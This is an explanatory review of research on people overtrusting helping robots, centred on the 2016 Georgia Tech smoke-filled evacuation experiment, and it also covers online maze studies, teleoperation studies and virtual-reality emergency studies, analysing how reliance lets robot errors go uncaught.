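# Human overtrust in helping robots and how it amplifies robot errors

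## What overtrust in a robot means and how it lets errors through

Overtrust in a robot means relying on it because one underestimates how likely it is to be wrong, how bad an error would be, or both. Much of the human-robot interaction research on overtrust concerns robots built to help, such as guides, household assistants and pet feeders. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a typical scene from a 2016 experiment. A volunteer opens a conference-room door onto a smoky hallway, where a robot with lit-up arms points to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway where the volunteer came in, which is marked with exit signs. The volunteer goes where the robot points, even if the same robot got lost on the way to the room.

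Every robot makes mistakes, and often the only remaining safeguard is the person next to it. The harm from those mistakes therefore depends partly on whether that person is still paying attention and willing to overrule the robot.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gave the dominant definition of trust in machines, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Under this definition, a person's expectation that a robot will help them counts as trust only if they have something to lose.

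Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, built their version around risk. For them trust is a belief that the other party will act so as to reduce one's risk, in a situation where one has staked something on what that party does. They preferred "risk" to "vulnerability" because risk has a precise definition that a programmer can put into a robot. Their running example is the game in which one person leans back and another catches them. The loss, L, is the gap between how the person fares if caught and how they fare if dropped. Multiply it by p, the chance of a drop, and the result is the risk:

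R = L × p

If several failures are possible, R is the sum of the products of L and p for each one. The person then weighs R against their aversion to that kind of risk. They base the decision on their estimates of L and p, which may be far from the true values.

By this definition, many interactions with robots involve no trust. In a trust fall, for example, leaning back must put the person's fate in the other party's hands, while standing still must be safe whatever the other party does. The person must prefer being caught to standing still, and standing still to being dropped. They must also think a catch is likely enough. Wagner and colleagues tested these conditions on 128 people, who read short stories and judged whether a character's choice showed trust. For stories that met the conditions, 93% of the answers agreed with the theory. For stories that did not, only 66% agreed, so people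 quite often see trust in situations that don't fit the definition. Answers to questionnaires that use the word "trust" may therefore not fit it either.

Reliance is what a person does, such as walking behind the robot or leaving it alone in the kitchen, whatever they say about trusting it. Compliance means doing what a robot asks or recommends. Lee and See place trust in the middle of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. A person may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or not use it because switching it on is more trouble than doing the job by hand.

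Research on alarms and detection aids defines compliance and reliance more narrowly. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compliance is the share of the aid's alarms that a screener accepts, and reliance is the share of its all-clears that the screener accepts. The wider senses suit robots better, but the narrow sense of reliance is still useful, because a household robot that keeps working without comment is giving a kind of standing all-clear, which takes no effort to accept. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, similarly distinguishes handing a task over, which is an active choice, from reliance, which can be completely passive.

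### Why a questionnaire and a behaviour can disagree

How much people say they trust a system only weakly predicts how much they rely on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that correlate the two and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. The link is sometimes stronger. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment with an automated aid that advised people on manoeuvres, trust ratings correlated with compliance at 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in the other. These correlations are high for this literature, but they still leave more than half of the variation in compliance unexplained. They may have been high because the aid was good and people who complied more also manoeuvred more safely, so people had less reason to act against their level of trust.

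Wagner and colleagues found in their own experiments that people's reported trust in a robot did not always match their behavior, and they offer several explanations. In one online study, a robot guided people through a simulated maze, with a cash bonus for getting out quickly. After bad guidance, people tended to report less trust but then followed the robot again in the next maze. They explained in their comments that a poor guide seemed better than none. People can therefore rely on a robot while fully aware that it guides poorly.

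People can also base their trust ratings on their own behaviour. After the smoke experiment, 81% of participants indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it. They seem to have inferred their trust from their actions. If so, the questionnaire adds almost nothing to the observation that they followed the robot.

Many participants in the smoke said they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost only at the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that following the robot in this case may not count as trust by their own definition, which requires the person to recognise an alternative. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* proposes more generally that trust affects what people do only when they face a salient choice and some risk. Experimenters can make the choice explicit. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe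 a virtual-reality emergency in which the robot tells participants beforehand that they may use any exit they see. Someone who then walks past an exit cannot have thought it was off limits, although they may still have missed it in the panic.

An experiment that records only who followed the robot has measured reliance. Showing that it also measured trust requires a separate argument. Reliance matters more for the harm that errors do, because a person who doesn't stop a robot's mistake lets it through even if they rate their trust in the robot at two out of seven.

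### What makes trust too much

*Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda from a 2020 workshop, criticized the field for lacking a shared framework for overtrust. At least three definitions are in use, and they classify some real cases differently.

In *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust*, Wagner and Nayyar (2018) analyze overtrust by which part of the risk equation a person gets wrong. In Holbrook and colleagues' summary, people overtrust a robot when they underestimate the potential harm of following it, the probability that its recommendation is faulty, or both. For example, a robot might carry hot soup through a room where a toddler is playing. One parent knows that the robot sometimes spills but has not thought about burns. Another has thought about burns but believes that the robot never spills. Both overtrust it, but the first needs to consider the burns, while the second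 needs to learn that it spills.

Calibrated trust matches what the robot can do in the current situation. Undertrust, the opposite of overtrust, means rejecting or overriding a robot that would have helped. Lee and See, who call it distrust, give the example of paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and lost the benefit. They also argue that trust should be not only at the right level overall but functionally specific, meaning that it matches what each part of a machine can do. For example, a person might reasonably trust a robot to carry plates but not to judge whether the leftovers are still safe to eat.

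*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021), a study of a pet-feeding robot, defines overtrust more loosely, as when a person "seemingly trusts—or at least uses" a system beyond its actual capabilities. This definition is appealing because use is easy to observe, and the paper is open about treating use as a stand-in for trust. But it includes someone who knows the robot isn't capable of the task and uses it anyway because they have nothing better. It also fits awkwardly with a robot that does the job it was built for but occasionally fails.

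In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) sent a robot to ask students to let it into a locked dormitory. They could not use Lee and See's definition, because the robot was not there to serve the students' goals. They defined overtrust as the "unfounded belief" that a robot does not intend to deceive or carry risk. That suits a security problem, where any unknown visitor carries some risk, but it is oddly narrow as a general definition, because it excludes someone who thinks a very dangerous robot is only slightly risky. The study also counted every successful entry as overtrust, even though some of the students who opened the door had said that the robot might be a bomb and so did not fit the definition.

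Wagner and Nayyar's definition handles these cases best, but it depends on what the person estimated, which researchers seldom ask about in experiments. Holbrook and colleagues cite the definition but measure overtrust by how far people follow the robot's bad advice.

### Why a bad outcome does not prove overtrust

Suppose a guide robot points the right way 95 times in 100, and a visitor who does not know the building would find the right way alone 80 times in 100. If a wrong turn is equally harmful in both cases, the visitor should follow the robot. The robot will still mislead the visitor 5 times in 100, but following it on those occasions is not a misjudgment. If an open door with a lit exit sign is in plain view, however, the visitor can be almost certain of the right way without the robot, and following it past the door is much harder to defend. This is why the marked exit in the smoke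 scene matters so much, as does whether people noticed it.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers 65 papers and finds that some definitions of appropriate trust are based on a system's general reliability and others on single outcomes. On one outcome-based definition, trust is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and does not follow incorrect advice, and anything else is overtrust or undertrust. By that definition, the visitor overtrusts the robot on each of the five bad days and could avoid doing so only by recognizing that day's advice as bad. Mehrotra and colleagues themselves compare the person's belief about a system's trustworthiness with its actual trustworthiness. By that comparison, someone who thinks the robot infallible overtrusts it on the 95 good days too, when nothing goes wrong.

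Counting outcomes does show that even well-calibrated trust can let errors through. The visitor who sensibly follows the robot without checking catches none of its five errors. Overtrust adds errors that a better-informed person would have stopped.

### The older research on automation

People overtrusted automation in cockpits and control rooms before they overtrusted robots. Mehrotra and colleagues trace the problem to the 1980s, when studies of computerised decision aids found that people accepted advice that was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. Writers often confuse two terms from that research, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine when other information contradicts it, as when a robot points one way and an exit sign points another. Complacency is the failure to keep checking a machine that seems to be working. As an example of unchecked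 automation, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

The evidence that trusting personalities cause such cases is poor. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See cautiously suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

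### Two kinds of error and three steps to catching one

An execution error is a failure to carry out the intended task, as when someone asks a household robot for a glass of water and it drops the glass. A goal error occurs when the robot carries out a task the person did not want, even if it does so perfectly. For example, someone says "clear the table", and the robot neatly puts a stack of half-finished tax papers in the recycling when the person wanted them on the desk. The robot made a mistake in goal inference, which is estimating what a person wants from what they do or say.

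In Lee and See's account, people base their trust in a machine on its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A year without a broken glass is good evidence that a robot carries things reliably, but weak evidence that it can infer what "clear" covers. The designers' purpose does not settle that either, because the robot has to make a new guess with each request. Someone whose trust lacks functional specificity will treat the robot's skill at carrying things as evidence that it also interprets requests well.

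To catch either kind of error, a person has to notice that something has happened, recognize it as the robot's mistake, and act in time to correct it. The catch rate is the share of errors that people correct this way. Amplification here means the increase in harm when people's reliance on a robot lowers the catch rate, even though the robot makes the same mistakes as before.

Reliance can interfere at each step. The owner of the tax papers may have stopped watching the robot months ago and be in another room, and so notice nothing. Or they may see that the papers are gone and assume they moved them themselves. In the smoke experiment, the volunteers could see where the robot was pointing, but a person who thinks the robot has better information will take an odd direction as a sign of that knowledge rather than a mistake. Alan Wagner, one of the experimenters, told Georgia Tech that people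 seem to believe such robots "know more about the world than they really do". People may also suspect a problem and not act on it, like the students who suspected a bomb but held the door open anyway. Even the right action will not save the papers if it comes after the recycling truck has left.

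## Following a faulty guide robot in a simulated fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, describes the best-known test of whether people would trust a robot to lead them out of a burning building, even after watching it guide badly a few minutes earlier. The test took place in a smoky hallway at Georgia Tech. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it get lost.

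### From the front door to the smoke

Most of the volunteers were college students. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the experimenters told them they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a comprehension test. The experimenters said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, and did not mention an emergency.

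Robinette described the robot in an NPR interview, WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016). It had a red base on four wheels, a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot", and two arms with LED wands. A hidden researcher drove it so the team could stage its mistakes. According to Wagner's slides in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, 13 people had an efficient guide and 13 had a circuitous one. The circuitous robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

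In the conference room, with the door closed, each volunteer filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile the experimenters filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot again. Its sign, dark during the walk, was now lit, and its arms pointed to the back of the building, where there was an exit they had never used and that had no exit sign. The front door they had come in through was marked with an exit sign.

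The experimenters had reason to expect some people to refuse to follow the robot. Georgia Tech reports that participants in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) studied the same question in virtual mazes. People also tend to leave a building by the door they came in. Wagner's slides link that habit to deadly crowding at exits, as in the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people. In the Georgia Tech hallway, all 26 people went a different way because a robot pointed there.

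The 100% following rate leaves out four volunteers. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people started the main experiment, two never left the conference room, and the researchers excluded another two. If the two who stayed in the room count as not following, the rate falls to 93%. They may not have been refusing to follow the robot, though, since plenty of people stay where they are when an alarm goes off.

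### How much 13 out of 13 can prove

All 13 people with the circuitous guide followed it in the smoke, but a sample this small leaves the true following rate uncertain. If a share q of all such people would follow, the chance that 13 out of 13 do so is q¹³. That chance is about 25% if q is 90%, and still about 12% if q is 85%. An exact 95% confidence interval excludes only the values of q that give this result a chance below 2.5%. Solving q¹³ = 0.025 gives q ≈ 0.75, so the result is compatible with a true following rate as low as about 75%, with one person in four not following a robot that has just got lost.

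Pooling all 26 people raises the lower limit to about 87%, but half of them had seen the robot make no mistakes, so the pooled figure is less informative about faulty robots.

Comparing the two groups is also difficult because everyone followed the good guide, so the experiment could not show how close any of them came to refusing. The bad guide's mistakes could have greatly reduced trust in it without changing anyone's choice. A volunteer might give the robot a 95% chance of knowing a safe way out, then lower that to 70% after watching it drive in circles. They would still follow it if they gave the smoky route to the front door a 50% chance of being safe.

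The experiment does provide good evidence against what the team expected. Robinette told Georgia Tech that they had thought people would not follow a robot that had proven itself untrustworthy. If even half of people refused to follow such a robot, the chance of 13 in a row following it would be about 1 in 8,000.

### Broken robots and a dark room

After everyone had followed the robot, the team looked for a failure bad enough to stop people from following it. They ran three small exploratory conditions, which Wagner's slides call broken robot, immobilized robot and incorrect guidance. Some volunteers saw the robot stop moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture across the doorway during the simulated fire.

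The slides list five people for the immobilized robot and six for incorrect guidance. Since 42 people took part in all, that leaves five for the broken robot. Robinette told WUSF that 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two stood with it, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was going on. For the dark room, Gizmodo reports that two people squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. The combined figures for the broken and immobilized robots were calculated by subtraction.

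| What the robot did | People | Followed | Stood with the robot | Went to the front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided well, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Got lost, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken or immobilized (two conditions) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to the dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

Nine out of ten people followed robots that had broken down or could not move, which is remarkable, although with so few people the true rate could be as low as about 55%. People were less likely to follow in the dark-room condition, and the difference was probably not luck. Across the main experiment and the dark-room condition, four of 32 people did not follow the robot, and all four were among the six in the dark-room condition. If the dark room had made no difference, this would happen only about once in 2,400 times. The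 researchers added this condition later instead of assigning people to it at random, so something else may have differed, but the robot's obvious mistake during the fire is the most likely cause.

The paper's abstract states that most people in this condition did not choose to leave safely the way they had come in. That is correct, since four of the six did not, but only two of those four obeyed the robot and went into the room. The claim that people will follow a robot into a dark, blocked room in a fire rests on those two. The other two stood still, so they neither obeyed the robot nor saved themselves. They may well have recognised that something was wrong but not known what to do instead, in which case they completed two of the three steps needed to catch an error.

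All six later said that they would not trust the robot again, including the two who had climbed past the couch for it.

This last condition also gives the most direct evidence of how many robot errors people catch, because only its six volunteers received a dangerous instruction, and two of them caught it. In the main experiment, the robot arguably made no error during the fire, because the back exit was real and the volunteers who followed the robot would have got out. The 13 people with the circuitous guide disregarded a warning about the robot, but it didn't direct them into danger.

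### Why people followed

The researchers' main guess, according to Georgia Tech, is that the robot became an "authority figure" and that people were more likely to trust it under the time pressure of an emergency. A reader of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* pointed out that "authority" can mean two things here. A fire warden has authority because people feel they should obey, while a map has authority because it contains information. People who follow a robot for its information should stop once it plainly has none, but people who feel they should obey might carry on. In the dark room test, some people stopped following the robot and others carried on.

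Attention may explain more than authority, since so few participants noticed the exit sign. They may have been absorbed in the robot or unable to see much else. The same reader, who had been through a smoke-filled evacuation exercise, judged from the team's video that visibility was down to a couple of feet and that the robot's lamps shone into people's faces. Either way, anyone who never considered the front door did not weigh the robot's record against an alternative. But three people did go to the front door, so at least some remembered it without needing the sign.

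A third explanation is that people believed the robot's label. According to Engadget, some participants said they followed the robot because of its "Emergency Guide Robot" sign. The researchers, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, call it concerning that participants seem to believe in the robot's "stated purpose" after seeing it make mistakes "in a related task". *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) mentions that in the group's earlier tests of robot designs, seemingly trivial additions such as signs could change the outcome of an experiment.

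The 2016 experiment cannot separate these explanations because the volunteers encountered the alarm, smoke, lights and lit sign together. Repeating it without the sign would test whether its label influenced people. Replacing the robot with a brightly lit arrow would show whether they were following a robot or just the most conspicuous direction in the hallway.

The answer would matter for design because engineers want some of these features. Wagner's 2021 paper recommends that evacuation robots be authoritative, with police-style beacons and forceful gestures, because getting people to leave is one of the hardest parts of an evacuation. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. But if lights and a commanding manner make people follow a working robot, they will probably make people follow a broken one too. The paper's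 first principle is that an evacuation robot must do no harm, and that no robot is better than one that adds to the risk. Given how people behaved in the hallway, meeting that principle depends almost entirely on the robot's reliability.

### Was it a mistake to follow?

Gizmodo defended the people who went to the back exit by suggesting that they might have thought the robot knew the fire was near the front door. The position of the smoke supports this, since the experimenters had filled the hallway through which people had entered. One of Schneier's readers objected that everyone learns to stay out of smoke and take the clearest way out. Someone who has just walked out into smoke could reasonably think the front route riskier than the robot's. We can't tell whether people overtrusted the robot just from the fact that they followed it, because that depends on how likely they thought it was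 to be wrong.

Another reader argued that getting lost on the way to a meeting room is weak evidence about whether a robot knows where the exits are, since this robot was labelled as an emergency guide and the walk was not an emergency. The argument has some merit, because a robot could have the exits stored correctly and still have trouble recognising a particular doorway, much as a car's navigation system can fail on one address and manage the next. People may even have taken the lit sign to mean that the robot had switched to the job it was built for.

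The researchers' brief answer is that the walk is a related task, which seems right. A robot that enters the wrong room may have a bad map or may not know where it is, and either fault would also make its directions to an exit unreliable.

The people who heard that the robot had broken down had an even stronger warning, but nine of the ten in the broken and immobilized conditions still followed it. One reader countered that people may assume somebody has fixed the robot once a member of staff has stepped in.

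Participants may also have trusted the people behind the robot. The experimenters had introduced it and told everyone to follow it, and nobody withdrew that instruction when the alarm sounded. Afterwards, most participants said that the robot seemed to know more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. The second belief was reasonable in a university building, and it was true of the main experiment, but a well-meaning designer can still build a robot that gets lost.

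Schneier wanted to know where a robot ranks among other authority figures, such as a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. The experiment can't show this, because all 42 participants had a robot guide rather than a human one. If people would follow a lost human just as readily, the finding would apply to guides in general. A faulty robot would be no safer to follow, but the finding would no longer suggest that people trust robots more than human guides.

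### Whether anyone believed in the fire

Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, according to Wagner's slides, although their scores on a confusion scale changed noticeably. The low realism scores are the most serious objection to the experiment, because a person who thinks the fire is fake has nothing to lose by following the robot, and trust, as Wagner and his colleagues use the word, requires a possible loss. The researchers raised this problem themselves. The Christian Science Monitor lists several possible explanations from their paper, including that participants knew they were in no real danger, that they were being polite, and that they thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

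The team's video gives some support to the last of these. One of Schneier's readers noticed a young man following the robot in tight circles during the walk, and doubted that the man thought this was the way to the conference room. He may have been doing what he thought the experiment required.

Two observations count against the idea that people were only playing along. Participants in the earlier simulations were in even less danger, yet they did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. And if the volunteers in the hallway had been willing to do anything the robot indicated, all six should have gone into the dark room. Neither observation is conclusive, because a robot on a screen is easier to ignore than one in the same hallway, and a blocked doorway could look like a fault in the experiment. The results are fairly good evidence of what people do when a robot directs them in a confusing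 situation with an alarm sounding, but weaker evidence of what they do when they fear for their lives.

Wagner (2021) accepts that data from an unconvincing emergency have uncertain value, and explains why a convincing one is hard to stage. People know they are in an experiment, an ethics board has to approve the deception, and anyone who panics could get hurt. On a campus, news spreads that the fire is fake, so the researchers have to finish within a few days and nights. These limits also help explain why the groups were so small.

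### Later experiments with physical robots

No later study appears to have repeated the 2016 experiment with a physical robot that first guides people badly and then directs them in an emergency. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a paper from Wagner's group, states that the earlier work "definitely demonstrated" that people tend to overtrust evacuation robots, but left many factors unexplored. "Definitely" is too strong for one experiment with 13 people in the crucial group. The group turned to virtual reality because physical evacuations are difficult and expensive to run. Wagner reports "mixed results" from the group's attempts to check simulation findings with physical experiments.

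As of 2021, Wagner knew of only one study outside his own group's research that had evaluated a physical robot in an evacuation experiment. In that study, by Boukas and colleagues, the robot persuaded about 12% of the evacuees to follow it. All 26 volunteers followed the Georgia Tech robot, but it guided them one at a time, with no crowd for them to follow instead, whereas Boukas and colleagues were studying how a robot could redirect part of a crowd.

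Other people make a large difference in simulations too. In an online experiment that Wagner describes, 75% of participants followed a robot that had made no mistakes and led them all the way to an exit. The figure was 45% when they saw a crowd run the other way. An earlier mistake, with no crowd, lowered it to 60%, a drop that could easily go unnoticed in a group of 13. When robots stayed in place and pointed, which is closer to what happened in the smoke, only 27% followed their directions, even without a mistake or a crowd. Either a physical robot in a real hallway is far more persuasive than one on a screen, or something particular to the 2016 set-up pushed people towards the back exit.

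Wagner's group has since returned to physical evacuations. For *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues filmed 14 people during a robot-guided evacuation and used the video to predict how evacuees move. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a larger series of experiments, which had nearly seventy participants when the paper was written. As in 2016, a smoke alarm goes off without warning, and each person can follow the robot to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they came. The researchers planned to test how people respond when the robot changes its directions halfway, when it sends them through a closed door, and when actors in the hallway ignore it. The actors would show whether people are more likely to disregard a robot after seeing someone else do so.

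## When a robot's failure does make people stop following it

Before their smoke experiment at Georgia Tech, Robinette and colleagues ran two online maze experiments (submitted to a journal in 2015 and published in 2017) and found that many people stopped following a robot after a single failure. In one of them, participants had to imagine that their lives were at stake, and nearly half of those the robot had guided badly chose to continue without it. In the smoke experiment, however, all 13 people who had seen the robot get lost followed it.

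### A maze for money and a maze for survival

Robinette and colleagues recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person chose whether to have a robot guide, then used the arrow keys to search a simulated office maze for its only exit. After a short survey, they made the same choice for a different maze.

An efficient robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. A circuitous one tried several wrong routes and took about 90 seconds. An incorrect one drove to a corner and stopped, at least 30 seconds away from the exit. The researchers had dropped four other failures after pilot runs, mostly because participants took so long to realise that anything was wrong. The robot always behaved the same way in both mazes, but participants did not know this.

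In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus by getting out within 30 seconds. After that, the bonus shrank steadily, reaching zero at 90 seconds. In the second, the researchers asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them that they would survive only if they found the exit within 60 seconds. The screen showed a countdown.

Participants also saw examples of how other people had fared. In the money game, people with a good guide typically earned about $1, people with a bad one earned about nothing, and people on their own earned about 50 cents. In the survival game, a good guide usually meant survival, a bad one usually didn't, and about half of the people without a robot survived. If p is the chance that the robot guides well, taking it is the better bet in the money game when

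p × $1 > $0.50

so p has to be above one half, and the same threshold applies to survival. Someone who has seen the robot once, and seen it fail, would struggle to defend a p that high unless they thought the failure was a fluke.

In the money game, 42 of the 60 people whom the robot had guided badly chose it again, although only 24 of the 60 said they trusted it. Of the 30 people it had guided efficiently, 25 chose it again. The difference of 13 percentage points could be due to chance. In the survival game the difference was 45 points, with 31 of 60 people choosing the robot again after a failure and 29 of 30 after good guidance. The type of failure hardly mattered. In the money game, 21 of 30 people chose the robot again after it took a circuitous route, and 21 of 30 after it stopped in a corner. In the survival game, the numbers were 15 of 30 and 16 of 30.

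Stated trust in the bad robot was about the same in both games, at 24 of 60 for money and 22 of 60 for survival. But people in the survival game were more likely to act on it. The correlation between trusting the robot and choosing it in the second maze was 0.42 in the money game and 0.745 in the survival game. (One survival player reported trusting the robot and then left it behind, explaining that they trusted it *not* to find the exit.)

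Robinette and colleagues think that a small bonus leaves too much room for other motives, such as fun. Their participants' comments support this only partly. At least 15 people in the money game and at least 13 in the survival game went back to a bad robot out of curiosity. The number who said they left the robot because it performed poorly differed more, with 15 in the money game and 25 in the survival game.

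The games differed in more than their stakes. In the survival game, the robot had waving arms and an emergency sign, and the instructions called the maze a building. The researchers designed the survival game after seeing the results of the money game, so they did not randomly assign people to one or the other. Imagined danger is the most likely cause of the difference in results, but not the only possible one.

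All these figures exclude people who turned the robot down in the first maze: 16 in the money game and 39 in the survival game, where many said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. The results therefore probably overstate how many people in general would follow a robot that has just failed. The smoke experiment did not exclude such people, since everyone had to follow the robot to the conference room, and this makes the contrast between the two experiments sharper.

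### Operators who could take the controls

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), participants were in charge of a real robot, which they took through a slalom course while doing a second task. They could let the robot drive itself or switch to a shared mode and do some of the driving. Their workload was so high that they needed the robot's autonomy to finish in time. On some stretches the robot became unreliable and made wrong turns. After each one, an audio message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty.

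The drops in reliability affected people's trust and how often and when they switched modes. According to Robinette and colleagues' summary, operators typically gave up on autonomy when the robot performed poorly. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) add that operators took longer to return to autonomy after it recovered than they had taken to leave it. However, their summary is confusing about which mode was failing.

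Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* and found a less clear result. They attributed only 39 of the 400 mode switches in the runs where reliability dropped to a warning about a wrong turn, so operators were evidently changing modes for many other reasons. Among those who reacted to a warning, people who had let more warnings go by reported less trust in the robot (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42).

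Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures cannot tell the robot's mistakes from their own, and settle for whichever mode is easier. A simpler explanation is that people who leave the robot in control for longer see it make more mistakes and so get more warnings. Either way, low trust did not reliably make operators take over.

Measured trust also depends on when researchers ask about it. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), operators reported their trust both during and after the run. The ratings at the end did not show the trust that operators had lost through early failures. Trust was also slow to change. Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how operators divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. A designer might therefore get operators to step in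 at the right moments without first changing their general opinion of the robot.

### An active shooter in virtual reality

Holbrook and colleagues designed a virtual-reality emergency that is more immersive than an online maze and easier to stage than smoke in a hallway. Participants think they are there to rate possible campus buildings, and they learn before the emergency that they may use any exit. They meet a physical robot in the laboratory, then put on a headset and see a virtual copy of the same room, with the same robot in the same place. They tour two buildings by sliding their feet in special shoes while sitting in a swivel chair. In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Soon afterwards there are gunshots, a bystander dies in front of the participant and a window shatters.

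In the baseline group, the robot announces that it will power down, leaving participants to decide for themselves. Another group has a humanoid robot, and the third has a less human-looking one. Both of these robots ask participants to follow them but give bad advice. They tell participants to hide even though there are exits nearby, then try to lead them away from the exits other people have just used to escape and toward a distant one close to the shooter.

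The baseline is an improvement on the smoke experiment, which had no group without a robot. If people with no guide also hide, hiding on a robot's advice is poor evidence of overtrust. The study can show how much a robot's advice changes what people do, and whether a humanoid changes it more. However, every robot in this design makes the two navigation errors, so without an error-free robot for comparison, the study can't show whether those earlier errors made anyone less willing to follow.

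As of December 2026, no published paper appears to give the study's results. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in 2023, without figures, that participants took the crisis seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier physical experiments. In UC Merced's undated interview *How I AI*, Holbrook describes "incredible amounts of overconformity and overtrust" in the laboratory's simulations, which include fires as well as shootings. People followed robots past clearly marked exits, and were significantly more likely to follow humanoids than mechanical-looking robots. In one study, over half the participants delayed leaving because the robot told them to stay. The interview does not include the number who delayed without a robot, which is needed to interpret that result.

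In *Red or Blue Door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual-reality maze with a drone's help and could follow or ignore its advice in each room. So few followed it that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis of how people respond when a robot fails them. Virtual reality alone, then, does not make people follow a robot's advice.

### Why the hallway was different

*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) describes the closest online counterpart to the smoke experiment, the evacuation in which some participants saw a crowd run the other way. As in the hallway experiment, the robot first led each person to a meeting room, with or without mistakes. The table compares the results Wagner reports for a robot that leads people all the way out with those from the mazes and the hallway.

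| Setting | Relied on the robot after good guidance | Relied on it after bad guidance | Where the robot had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online maze, money | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | Finding an exit |
| Online maze, survival | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) | Finding an exit |
| Online evacuation, no crowd | 75% | 60% | Finding a meeting room |
| Online evacuation, crowd running the other way | 45% | Under 12% | Finding a meeting room |
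| Physical evacuation with smoke | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | Finding a meeting room |

Each row compares people within one experiment, and the two online evacuation rows also come from the same experiment. Any other comparison between rows relies on inference across studies that differ in several ways. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between the survival maze and the hallway. If the setting made no difference, all 13 people in the hallway would have followed the robot only about once in 1,700 times. The same calculation for the money maze and the hallway gives about once in 60.

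Fear is an unlikely explanation. In the mazes, people who imagined danger were choosier about the robot, and the volunteers in the smoke did not find their emergency very realistic. Real fear may work differently from imagined fear, though. Wagner argues that people in an emergency tend to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. No experiment appears to have varied how frightened people are while keeping the robot and its failure the same. Holbrook and colleagues were adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make virtual injuries hurt, which would make such an experiment possible.

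People may also find it harder to walk away from a robot in front of them than from one on a screen. Researchers have compared the two directly, but have not tested whether people keep following a guide that has failed. Wagner reports that people understood a guide robot's directions about equally well in simulation, on video and in person. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people trusted a robot's advice no more in person than on a screen.

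Physical robots can lose people's trust. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid, and grew more suspicious of it when it made errors. According to George Mason University, trust fell faster when the robot was expressive than when it was motionless.

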